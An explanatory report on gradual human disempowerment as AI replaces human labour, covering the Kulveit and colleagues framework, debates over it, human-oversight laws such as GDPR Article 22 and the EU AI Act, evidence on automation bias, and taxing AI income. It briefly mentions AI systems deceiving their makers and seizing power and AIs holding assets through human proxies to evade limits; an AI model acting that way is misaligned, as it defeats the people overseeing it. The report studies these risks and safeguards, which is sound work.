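# Institutional safeguards against human disempowerment during a slow AI transition

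## How people could lose influence gradually, and what extra time is meant to buy

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. Most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with abrupt events, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon, or an AI system deceiving its makers and then seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a slower route to a similar end. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference that July.

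Gradualism is the view that societies should spread the transition to advanced AI over many years or decades. Its supporters hope to use the time to build safeguards: laws that make a named person answer for important decisions, schemes that share AI-generated wealth widely, ways for citizens to keep something that those in power need, and AI tools that help the public watch its government. Whether any of these would work depends on how people come to lose influence.

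### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. They attribute the pattern to explicit control and implicit alignment. Explicit control refers to the formal ways people steer institutions, such as voting, lawsuits and consumer choice. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Even a dictator, for example, has to feed the farmers and the soldiers. Nobody designed this protection, and it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

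AI weakens implicit alignment directly. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in the job loses ground to competitors that use machines. This can happen even if nobody wishes people harm and the AI systems follow their instructions faithfully. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of surgery in an interview published in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. When machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human operate will look reckless, even if everyone is fond of human surgeons. Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that in principle there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but he replies that the trouble of dealing with slow and unreliable workers can exceed the value of their work. Few firms, for example, would want to hire twelve-year-olds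 at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it.

Explicit control then weakens too, because today the threat of strikes and unrest helps deter governments from ignoring votes. Losses of influence in one part of society also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which loosens the rules and brings more automation.

How well institutions serve people now is disputed. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that no single group ever was, but that systems which failed people badly enough broke down or were replaced, because they depended on people. Duvenaud concedes more to Cowen, because he thinks citizens' control over their states has always been weak and that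 states served citizens mainly because they needed them. If he is right, people will have less to fall back on once states no longer need them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a later critique, argues that the framework assumes enough alignment today for societies to correct their own mistakes, and that if Kulveit and colleagues overestimate this alignment, policies based on their account will repeat the error.

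### A state that lives on AI profits

A government might get most of its revenue from taxing wages and what wage-earners buy. As AI takes over more of the work, wages bring in less revenue, and the government taxes the profits of AI instead. At first this may go well, with cheaper goods and services and plenty of revenue for the government.

If AI replaces human workers, governments will lose a financial reason to invest in their citizens. An educated and healthy workforce now pays for itself in later tax receipts, but a school would then be an expense with no return to the treasury. Freedom of movement would also lose its economic value to the state. Duvenaud thinks the Canadian government ended Covid lockdowns earlier than health officials would have liked because it needed people back at work. This is an anecdote, and impatient voters could have had the same effect, but it illustrates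 the kind of pressure that would disappear.

AI also takes over the state's own work, from administration to policing and eventually fighting. Replacing the human staff removes the people who might refuse an order. Duvenaud notes that anyone who declares himself president on the radio today still has to win over a great many soldiers, whereas with an automated army he would need only the few people who hold the administrator's password.

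Meanwhile, most citizens live on government payments. They have free time, and the obvious way for them to get richer is to campaign for larger payments. Duvenaud expects this to make politics more fraught, giving the government more reason to curb protest and, since nobody has to get to work, less to lose by doing so. People also have fewer means of protest. Canadian truckers, for example, could block the capital during the pandemic because they had trucks. Elections may continue, but candidates will promise to keep humans in charge and then find that any country that slows automation falls behind its rivals.

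Several steps in this argument are weaker than they look. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make leaders strip rights from a population that is still wealthy and attached to democracy. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion but does not think the tie between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks the ability to stop working or to rebel matters more. Oil-dependent states are the nearest existing comparison, and Duvenaud himself cites Saudi Arabia and Norway, which have turned out very differently.

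Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens could lose power to a small number of owners, executives and officials. But he finds little argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* itself that those few would then lose power too, as long as AI systems do what they are told. The two outcomes may feel similar to an ordinary citizen, but the difference matters for safeguards because any humans still in charge could keep or break promises to everyone else.

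### Losing a say, and losing more than that

Disempowerment can be relative, meaning people are well off but have little say over where their society is going, or absolute, meaning their basic freedoms and needs are at risk.

Duvenaud expects the relative form to come first and thinks it could last a long time, with people living in luxurious apartments while a machine economy grows around them. He expects the danger to basic needs to come later, when that economy has doubled so many times that it runs short of land or energy. Using an acre to house one family then looks wasteful, given what else the acre could support. He sees property taxes as a mild precedent, since they already push elderly owners out of houses larger than they need. Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources within reach of such an economy, so leaving people a share of it would barely reduce what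 the economy could use. Duvenaud replied that somebody has to be able to make that bargain on everyone's behalf and enforce it, because growth is otherwise piecemeal and some neighbour will always want the next plot.

Kulveit and colleagues regard absolute disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, because people who command no resources may be unable even to keep themselves alive. Relative disempowerment is more dangerous in one way, because people who are comfortable have little reason to act during what may be the last period when they can.

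### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

"Gradual Disempowerment" sorts possible remedies into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole social systems.

Researchers have begun trying to measure disempowerment. Deger Turan, a co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions on which forecasters can bet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots. It links these signs to society at large through competition. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but outcompete people working alone, more and more important work will drift away from those values. This is still evidence about individuals, though, and the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe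 is more permanent and structural. Duvenaud acknowledges that a good index would be hard to make. A person who relies on AI for better decisions may be gaining power or giving it up, and the two look the same for a long while. Any official measure, such as the human share of national income, would also become a target, and people would fight over who counts as human.

To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight of key decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or trading in markets, and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. They judge these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because whoever adopts them is at a disadvantage to competitors who don't, and the disadvantage grows as AI improves. Mowshowitz adds that the limits can be evaded. People can hold assets on behalf of an AI that formally owns nothing,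 and a human overseer who doesn't understand the decisions and expects to lose the job for slowing things down will probably approve all of them.

Measures to strengthen human influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI output be understandable to people, forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. Their advantage is that they need not hold AI back. Mowshowitz expects societies to try versions of all of them anyway, but he does not expect them to address the central problem, which is that people have stopped being useful.

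Aligning whole social systems is a research programme more than a remedy. It aims to understand how a civilisation of people and AI could keep serving human values, drawing on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. Kulveit and colleagues say that the field lacks even a convincing picture of what success would look like. They conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

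### The argument for a slower transition

If nobody has a plan, more time to find one sounds attractive. The gradualist argument has three premises:

1. Safeguards take years to build.
2. People can build them only while they still have influence.
3. A slower transition lengthens the period in which people have influence.

A slower transition therefore gives people a better chance of having safeguards in place when they need them. Both the AI 2040 plan, which proposes to use an extra decade, and new calls in 2026 to slow AI down rely on this reasoning.

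The premise that safeguards take time to build is the easiest to accept, since laws and tax systems take years even when nobody opposes them. Mowshowitz argues against leaving the problem to a future, smarter AI because some measures need lead time and some steps, such as releasing very powerful systems to everyone, cannot be undone.

The premise about influence follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Duvenaud's version adds a complication. He says people now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating. Later, their influence will fall while their ability to coordinate rises, largely because of AI. The outcome depends on whether coordination improves before influence declines. A general slowdown might therefore delay the tools for coordination along with the danger. Duvenaud would probably want those tools developed faster, though he admits that AI systems may find them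 easier to use than people do.

Whether slowing down preserves people's influence depends on what slows down. People lose influence as organisations hand work over to AI, and that can continue with existing models after the development of new ones has stopped. Mowshowitz thinks restraining the use of AI would be far harder than pausing its development, because every firm and every country gains by using it. *Gradual* may not mean slow, either. He cites Benjamin Todd's summary of the paper, which puts the process at perhaps five to ten years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues unhindered, when in reality society shapes it. Some delay may therefore happen without anyone planning it, but then there would be no programme for using the extra time.

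Even if all three premises hold, the protection can fail at three points. One is that the safeguard may not work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests testing whether people can still reverse a delegation to AI in practice, whatever rights they formally hold. A hospital or bank may keep full legal authority over a system and be able to turn it off, yet have no other way to do the work. Backup systems, staff who retain the old skills and rehearsed changeovers would make switching it off more practical.

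Or people may never build the safeguard. Duvenaud remarks that nobody is against better institutions, but general approval does not by itself produce a statute or a budget.

A later government may cut or remove a universal payment that parliament has approved. Extra time seems to help least with this problem. More years may well produce a better law and a larger majority for it, but the law still has to survive after citizens have lost the leverage they used to win it.

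### Whether a peaceful decline would be so bad

All this assumes that people ought to keep their influence. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questioned that on 30 January 2025, a few hours after Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did in the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, and most other people gained. Humans might likewise lose power to AIs with different goals and still live well by trading with them, and the AIs might deserve moral consideration.

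Other readers asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people could live on their property, as retirees live on savings, and that the law would protect them, as it already protects each of us from a society that could easily overpower us. Critics replied that if AIs earn higher returns on capital than people do, AIs will end up owning nearly all of it. They also doubted that the law would protect people from AIs, since chimpanzees could hardly have devised a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

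Duvenaud reads the history of the aristocrats as a warning. They owned the land, had the connections and could see the new industries coming, but they still missed most of the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, though he gives no figures. He does not claim that humans must always count for more than AIs, and he argues that people who keep control can choose to create a world of flourishing AIs if it would be a good one. If they lose control through competition, they get whatever grows fastest, which would be worth having only by luck.

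Wiblin raised a harder case with Duvenaud. Somebody who expects humans to exploit conscious AIs indefinitely might want AIs to take over to prevent it. Duvenaud replied that AIs still caught in competition could create and mistreat underlings of their own. This is a fair objection to letting control drift to AIs, but a weaker one to a handover that people have thought about and chosen. Duvenaud does not really oppose such a handover, though. He expects AI to make most decisions in a good future, provided that people, if asked, would approve of how things are going. He and Barnett still differ largely in how much they trust the law. The decline Barnett describes stays peaceful only while courts and property rights keep protecting people who can no longer enforce them.

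## Laws requiring a human to decide and to answer for the decision

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule requiring a named person to make or approve a decision and answer for it. It is the most direct of the proposed safeguards because it keeps people in their posts even if a machine could do the work better. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile. Many governments have since written similar rules, so there is a record of how they have worked in practice.

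### Four ways to write the rule

The strictest version requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A welfare office might let software draft a refusal, but a caseworker would have to sign it. The check comes before any harm, but the number of staff has to grow with the number of decisions.

A right of appeal is cheaper, because a person reviews the machine's decision only if somebody complains. It doesn't help people who don't realise they have grounds to complain or can't face the paperwork. It can also leave the underlying fault in place. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and sent out debt notices automatically. Tribunal members began striking down individual debts in 2017, but the department kept using the method until 2019. A federal judge later put the sum wrongly claimed at A$1.73 billion, from about 433,000 people.

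Lawmakers can instead make one senior officer liable for the system as a whole. British regulators have been able to do something similar in banking since 2016, by penalising senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area. This allows one officer to answer for a million automated decisions. Because the officer will not have seen most of them, regulators judge how carefully he or she ran the system.

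A ban on AI owning assets or holding office keeps formal ownership and office in human hands. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, where many large American companies register, already requires company directors to be natural persons. But a human director can follow an AI's advice on every vote, and people can hold property on an AI's behalf, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

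### When a machine's score counts as the decision

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the processing necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the decision can be automated, but people can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

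The article's weak point is the word "solely". It doesn't cover software that only supports a human decision, which seems to exempt a bank if a clerk has to click a button before each refusal goes out. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scored people's creditworthiness for banks, which then decided on the loans. The ruling, announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), held that the score is itself an automated decision if the banks give it a determining role in granting credit.

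According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the judges relied on the German court's account that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. They also worried that applicants would otherwise lose rights that come with Article 22, including the right to information about the logic behind an automated decision.

Since the SCHUFA ruling, a bank has a weaker defence if its staff approve credit scores only as a formality, because courts can examine how staff use a score as well as who signs the decision. However, someone still has to show how often staff depart from the score, and the bank holds those figures.

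Britain has put a similar test into statute. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The reform defines human involvement more strictly than before, but it also lets organisations make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided that people can object and reach a human.

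The EU has considered loosening Article 22 as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to agree the final law with the European Parliament.

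### Oversight by design, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act puts the first duty on companies that make AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these providers to design each system so that people can oversee it while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

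The provider must also enable the overseers to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to reject it. This is a modest demand, since Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive the second check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

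None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. Until then, companies can go on deploying these systems without having to meet the duties.

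### Companies that people own and AIs run

A different approach is to accept that AIs will make most decisions and try to make sure that somebody answers for them. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AIs would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

The owners would have to disclose their identities. An AI manager would hold a cryptographic key to the company and could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as a token for purchases of up to $100. If an AI used one of these credentials, the law would treat the act as the company's own, and investigators could trace it to the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect governments will eventually have to make registration compulsory for AIs that act in public. Businesses would have to check an AI's credentials much as banks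 check their customers.

The owners would normally risk only the money they had put in, though courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had left the company with too little capital or used it to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues do not want to rely on owners alone, because an owner often can't foresee what a swarm of AI agents will do, and punishing people for harms they could not have prevented does not deter those harms. The company's own assets would therefore be at stake, which would give AIs that needed those assets for their goals a reason to obey the law, even if obeying it was not itself one of their goals.

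This arrangement gives victims someone to sue, but it leaves hardly any people making decisions. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that someone will receive the returns from automation even without A-corps, quite possibly the few companies that own the technology, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Much then depends on whether governments keep taxing A-corps and sharing out the money.

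### What reviewers do in practice

Rules that require a person to take part in each decision assume that the person will exercise judgement. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' freedom to depart from the algorithm, and some asked for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms.

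From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) that clerks had little time to consider the details, worried about their supervisors' reaction and thought the software objective. A low override rate doesn't prove that review has failed, since an accurate system needs few corrections. But lack of time and fear of a supervisor could lead clerks to leave a profile unchanged even when it was wrong.

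Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers know the correct answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 of them in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small (0.23 standard deviations) but statistically significant.

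Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better than the AI seem to have been better at judging when to trust it.

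These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. Their numbers are out of date, but the pattern is discouraging for human review because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The trial was small, and the planted errors were far more frequent than the errors real tools make. Rarer errors could be even harder to catch, though, because people who almost always see good advice have less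 reason to check it.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an accuracy–trust paradox. The more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% a few months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

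Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi raised the same worry about AI agents in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They also argued that people pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found signs of this among programmers. New users of Anthropic's coding tool let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening, which may well be a better use of their attention.

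### Time and errors

Part of the difficulty is that proper review takes time. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each case, without breaks. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one clerk can do 48 a day, so the office needs nine clerks, although the employer can formally comply with the law by using only one.

More time will not help if reviewers can't tell good decisions from bad ones. In a second illustration, an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers catch 40 of the errors, leaving 60, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198. The total rises from 100 errors to 258.

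The same reviewers would have helped with a worse machine. If the AI had got 1,000 cases wrong, they would have corrected 400 and spoiled 180, cutting the total to 780. In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct decisions, then review reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

These reviewers do more good than harm only when the AI's error rate is above about 4.8%. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one for their review to help.

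The calculation treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are. Wrongly refusing someone disability benefit may matter far more than wrongly paying it. An office could let reviewers overturn only refusals, or send them only the cases the AI is unsure about. Reviewers who are less accurate overall can still help if they notice things the AI misses and otherwise leave its decisions alone. But these approaches all limit human intervention. Once AI is more accurate than its reviewers, a general rule that people must approve every decision will usually reduce accuracy, and its supporters have to defend it on grounds of accountability.

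### Someone to answer for the decision

The case for accountability is that people can question an official, demand reasons and take the official to court. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI decision-making will become too complex for people to review meaningfully, and that reviewing it may require more AI. An official can also refuse to carry out an order, which is a separate source of bargaining leverage.

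An official with no real power over the outcome cannot provide this accountability and instead becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, coined in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Such a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

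In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving and had not designed its own system to alert her to a coming collision.

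The usual remedies try to give the reviewer control to match the blame:

- **Workload limits.** A cap on cases per reviewer prevents the 72-second review. It is easy to inspect, but also the most expensive remedy.
- **Authority to refuse.** The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, or whose promotion depends on speed, does not have that authority in practice.
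- **Logged reasons.** Reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed. If only disagreement needs a written reason, agreeing is the quicker choice. A reviewer can also have an AI write the reasons, so a log is weak evidence on its own.

Inspectors can also test reviewers directly. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray pictures to see whether screeners notice them. An agency could similarly slip known errors into a caseworker's queue. Green would go further and require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned and submit that evidence for public approval.

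A second reviewer will catch only some of the false matches that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 36% will get past both. The real share is probably higher, because both reviewers are looking at the same match from the same machine and are likely to make the same mistakes.

All this favours making a senior officer liable for the whole system rather than making clerks approve each case. The officer can decide whether to use the AI, when to switch it off and how many staff to hire, so the person held liable also has control. But the state then needs one officer where it used to need hundreds of clerks, so the rule can preserve accountability while doing very little to keep institutions dependent on people.

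### How requirements loosen

Utah has already set out a schedule for reducing human review. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the terms reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

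This seems sensible for acne creams, because doctors' time is scarce and the state is collecting evidence before it relaxes the check. However, the evidence at each stage is thin. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a heart drug. If each relaxed rule becomes the precedent for the next, regulators could end up applying the same schedule used for acne creams to riskier medicines.

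Kulveit and colleagues give a more general reason to expect loosening. Following rules that limit AI often means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the stronger the incentive to get round the rules. A firm weighs the cost of compliance against the likely penalty. In the illustration above, compliance costs the wages of eight extra clerks. As AI gets cheaper and better, the firm also gives up faster service and fewer mistakes, so a fine that was large enough to deter it at first may become too small. The AI Act partly allows for this by setting fines for breaches of its high-risk rules at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But a firm pays the fine only if somebody detects that its reviewers are not really reviewing.

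Firms can also legally avoid a requirement by lobbying for exceptions or moving the work abroad. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such limits depend on international coordination, because without it the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

Developers could make evasion harder by building the requirement into the AI itself. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code could stop an AI from bypassing a reviewer, but a company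 could still give the reviewer 400 cases a day, and it can rewrite the code.

### Military decisions

The pressure to remove people from decisions is strongest in war, where a slower decision can mean defeat. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

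An earlier promise was narrower but did appear in writing. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but "involved" could mean almost anything. A commander who only glances at an AI's list of targets before approving it is involved. In April 2024 +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system recommended. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must examine each target independently.

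Even a precise written agreement would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with nuclear treaties, which rely on physical measurements. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test exists for AI systems. A rival government would also want to know whether an officer had really considered the machine's advice before approving it. Civilian regulators have not yet found a reliable way to establish this for job centre clerks.

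## Taxing AI when wages no longer fund the state

Case reviewers, courts and inspectors cost money, and most rich countries raise that money mainly by taxing wages. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, about 60% in the United States. If it fell to 45%, the revenue from a 30% tax on all wages would fall from 18% of GDP to 13.5%, just when more people may have lost their jobs and need support.

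### The most that wages can yield

The government could raise the rate, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out where that point lies. Let α be capital's share of income, so that labour's share is 1 − α. Let ε be the elasticity of labour supply, meaning that people work about ε% less when the part of their pay that they keep falls by 1%. A tax on wages at rate τ then raises revenue in proportion to

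τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).

The first term is the state's cut of each dollar of wages. The second is the fall in total wages as people work less. Its exponent is smaller than ε because wages rise when labour is scarcer, which makes up part of the loss. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where the state collects this share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.5 and capital taking 40% of income, as it does now, the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 46% of GDP. If capital takes 55%, the ceiling is about 37%, and if it takes 90%, about 10%. Reaching these ceilings would take tax rates of about 77%, 82% and 95%, so real governments would run into trouble at much lower rates.

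For comparison, all US taxes now come to about 25% of GDP. On the same assumptions, once labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on wages could raise that much. The formula holds the capital stock and other taxes fixed, and it measures revenue as a share of GDP rather than in dollars. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI might enlarge the economy so much that total wages rise even as labour's share shrinks.

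### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the labour share might fall and how much the economy might grow meanwhile. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, where Korinek is head of transformative AI economic studies (Michigan Public, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). The paper models an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It gives three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

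| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

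In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of all tasks in the economy and does nine in ten of these without a worker, and no new tasks for people appear. Total labour income hardly changes, because workers get 45% of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, which equals about 60% of the original economy (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Total pay in cognitive occupations ends up 31% lower than it would have been without AI, while electricians, builders and others whose work AI doesn't touch gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

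The finding that total labour income stays stable depends on how easily Korinek and colleagues assume the economy can add capital, such as data centres and machines. If adding capital is harder than they assume, GDP rises by only 21% and the labour share falls to 41%, which puts labour income about 17% below its level without AI. If investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at today's rate of return, labour income ends up about 17% higher. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could undercut the workers who gain in these scenarios, and this is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

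### Whether workers need their share or only their income

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that people worry too much about the labour share. He starts from an economy that would grow at 2% a year without AI and pay workers 60% of GDP. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy is about 34% larger after ten years than it would have been, so workers' total income would match what it would have been without AI even if their share fell to 45%. At 10% growth, a 28% share would be enough. If their share fell further, to 22.9%, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the difference.

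Tabarrok worries about slow growth combined with a falling labour share, and Korinek and colleagues show that this combination is possible. In one variant, AI automates a lot of work without making it much more productive, and capital is hard to add. GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, adds that a government could compensate workers in large part by changing what it taxes. If workers receive 45% of income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar moved from a tax on wages to a tax on consumption saves them 55 cents. Shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would therefore save them 2.75% of GDP without raising total tax revenue. The gain would probably be smaller in the short run, because workers tend to spend a larger share of their income than rich owners do. People with no wages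 would gain nothing from a cut in wage taxes and would still need payments.

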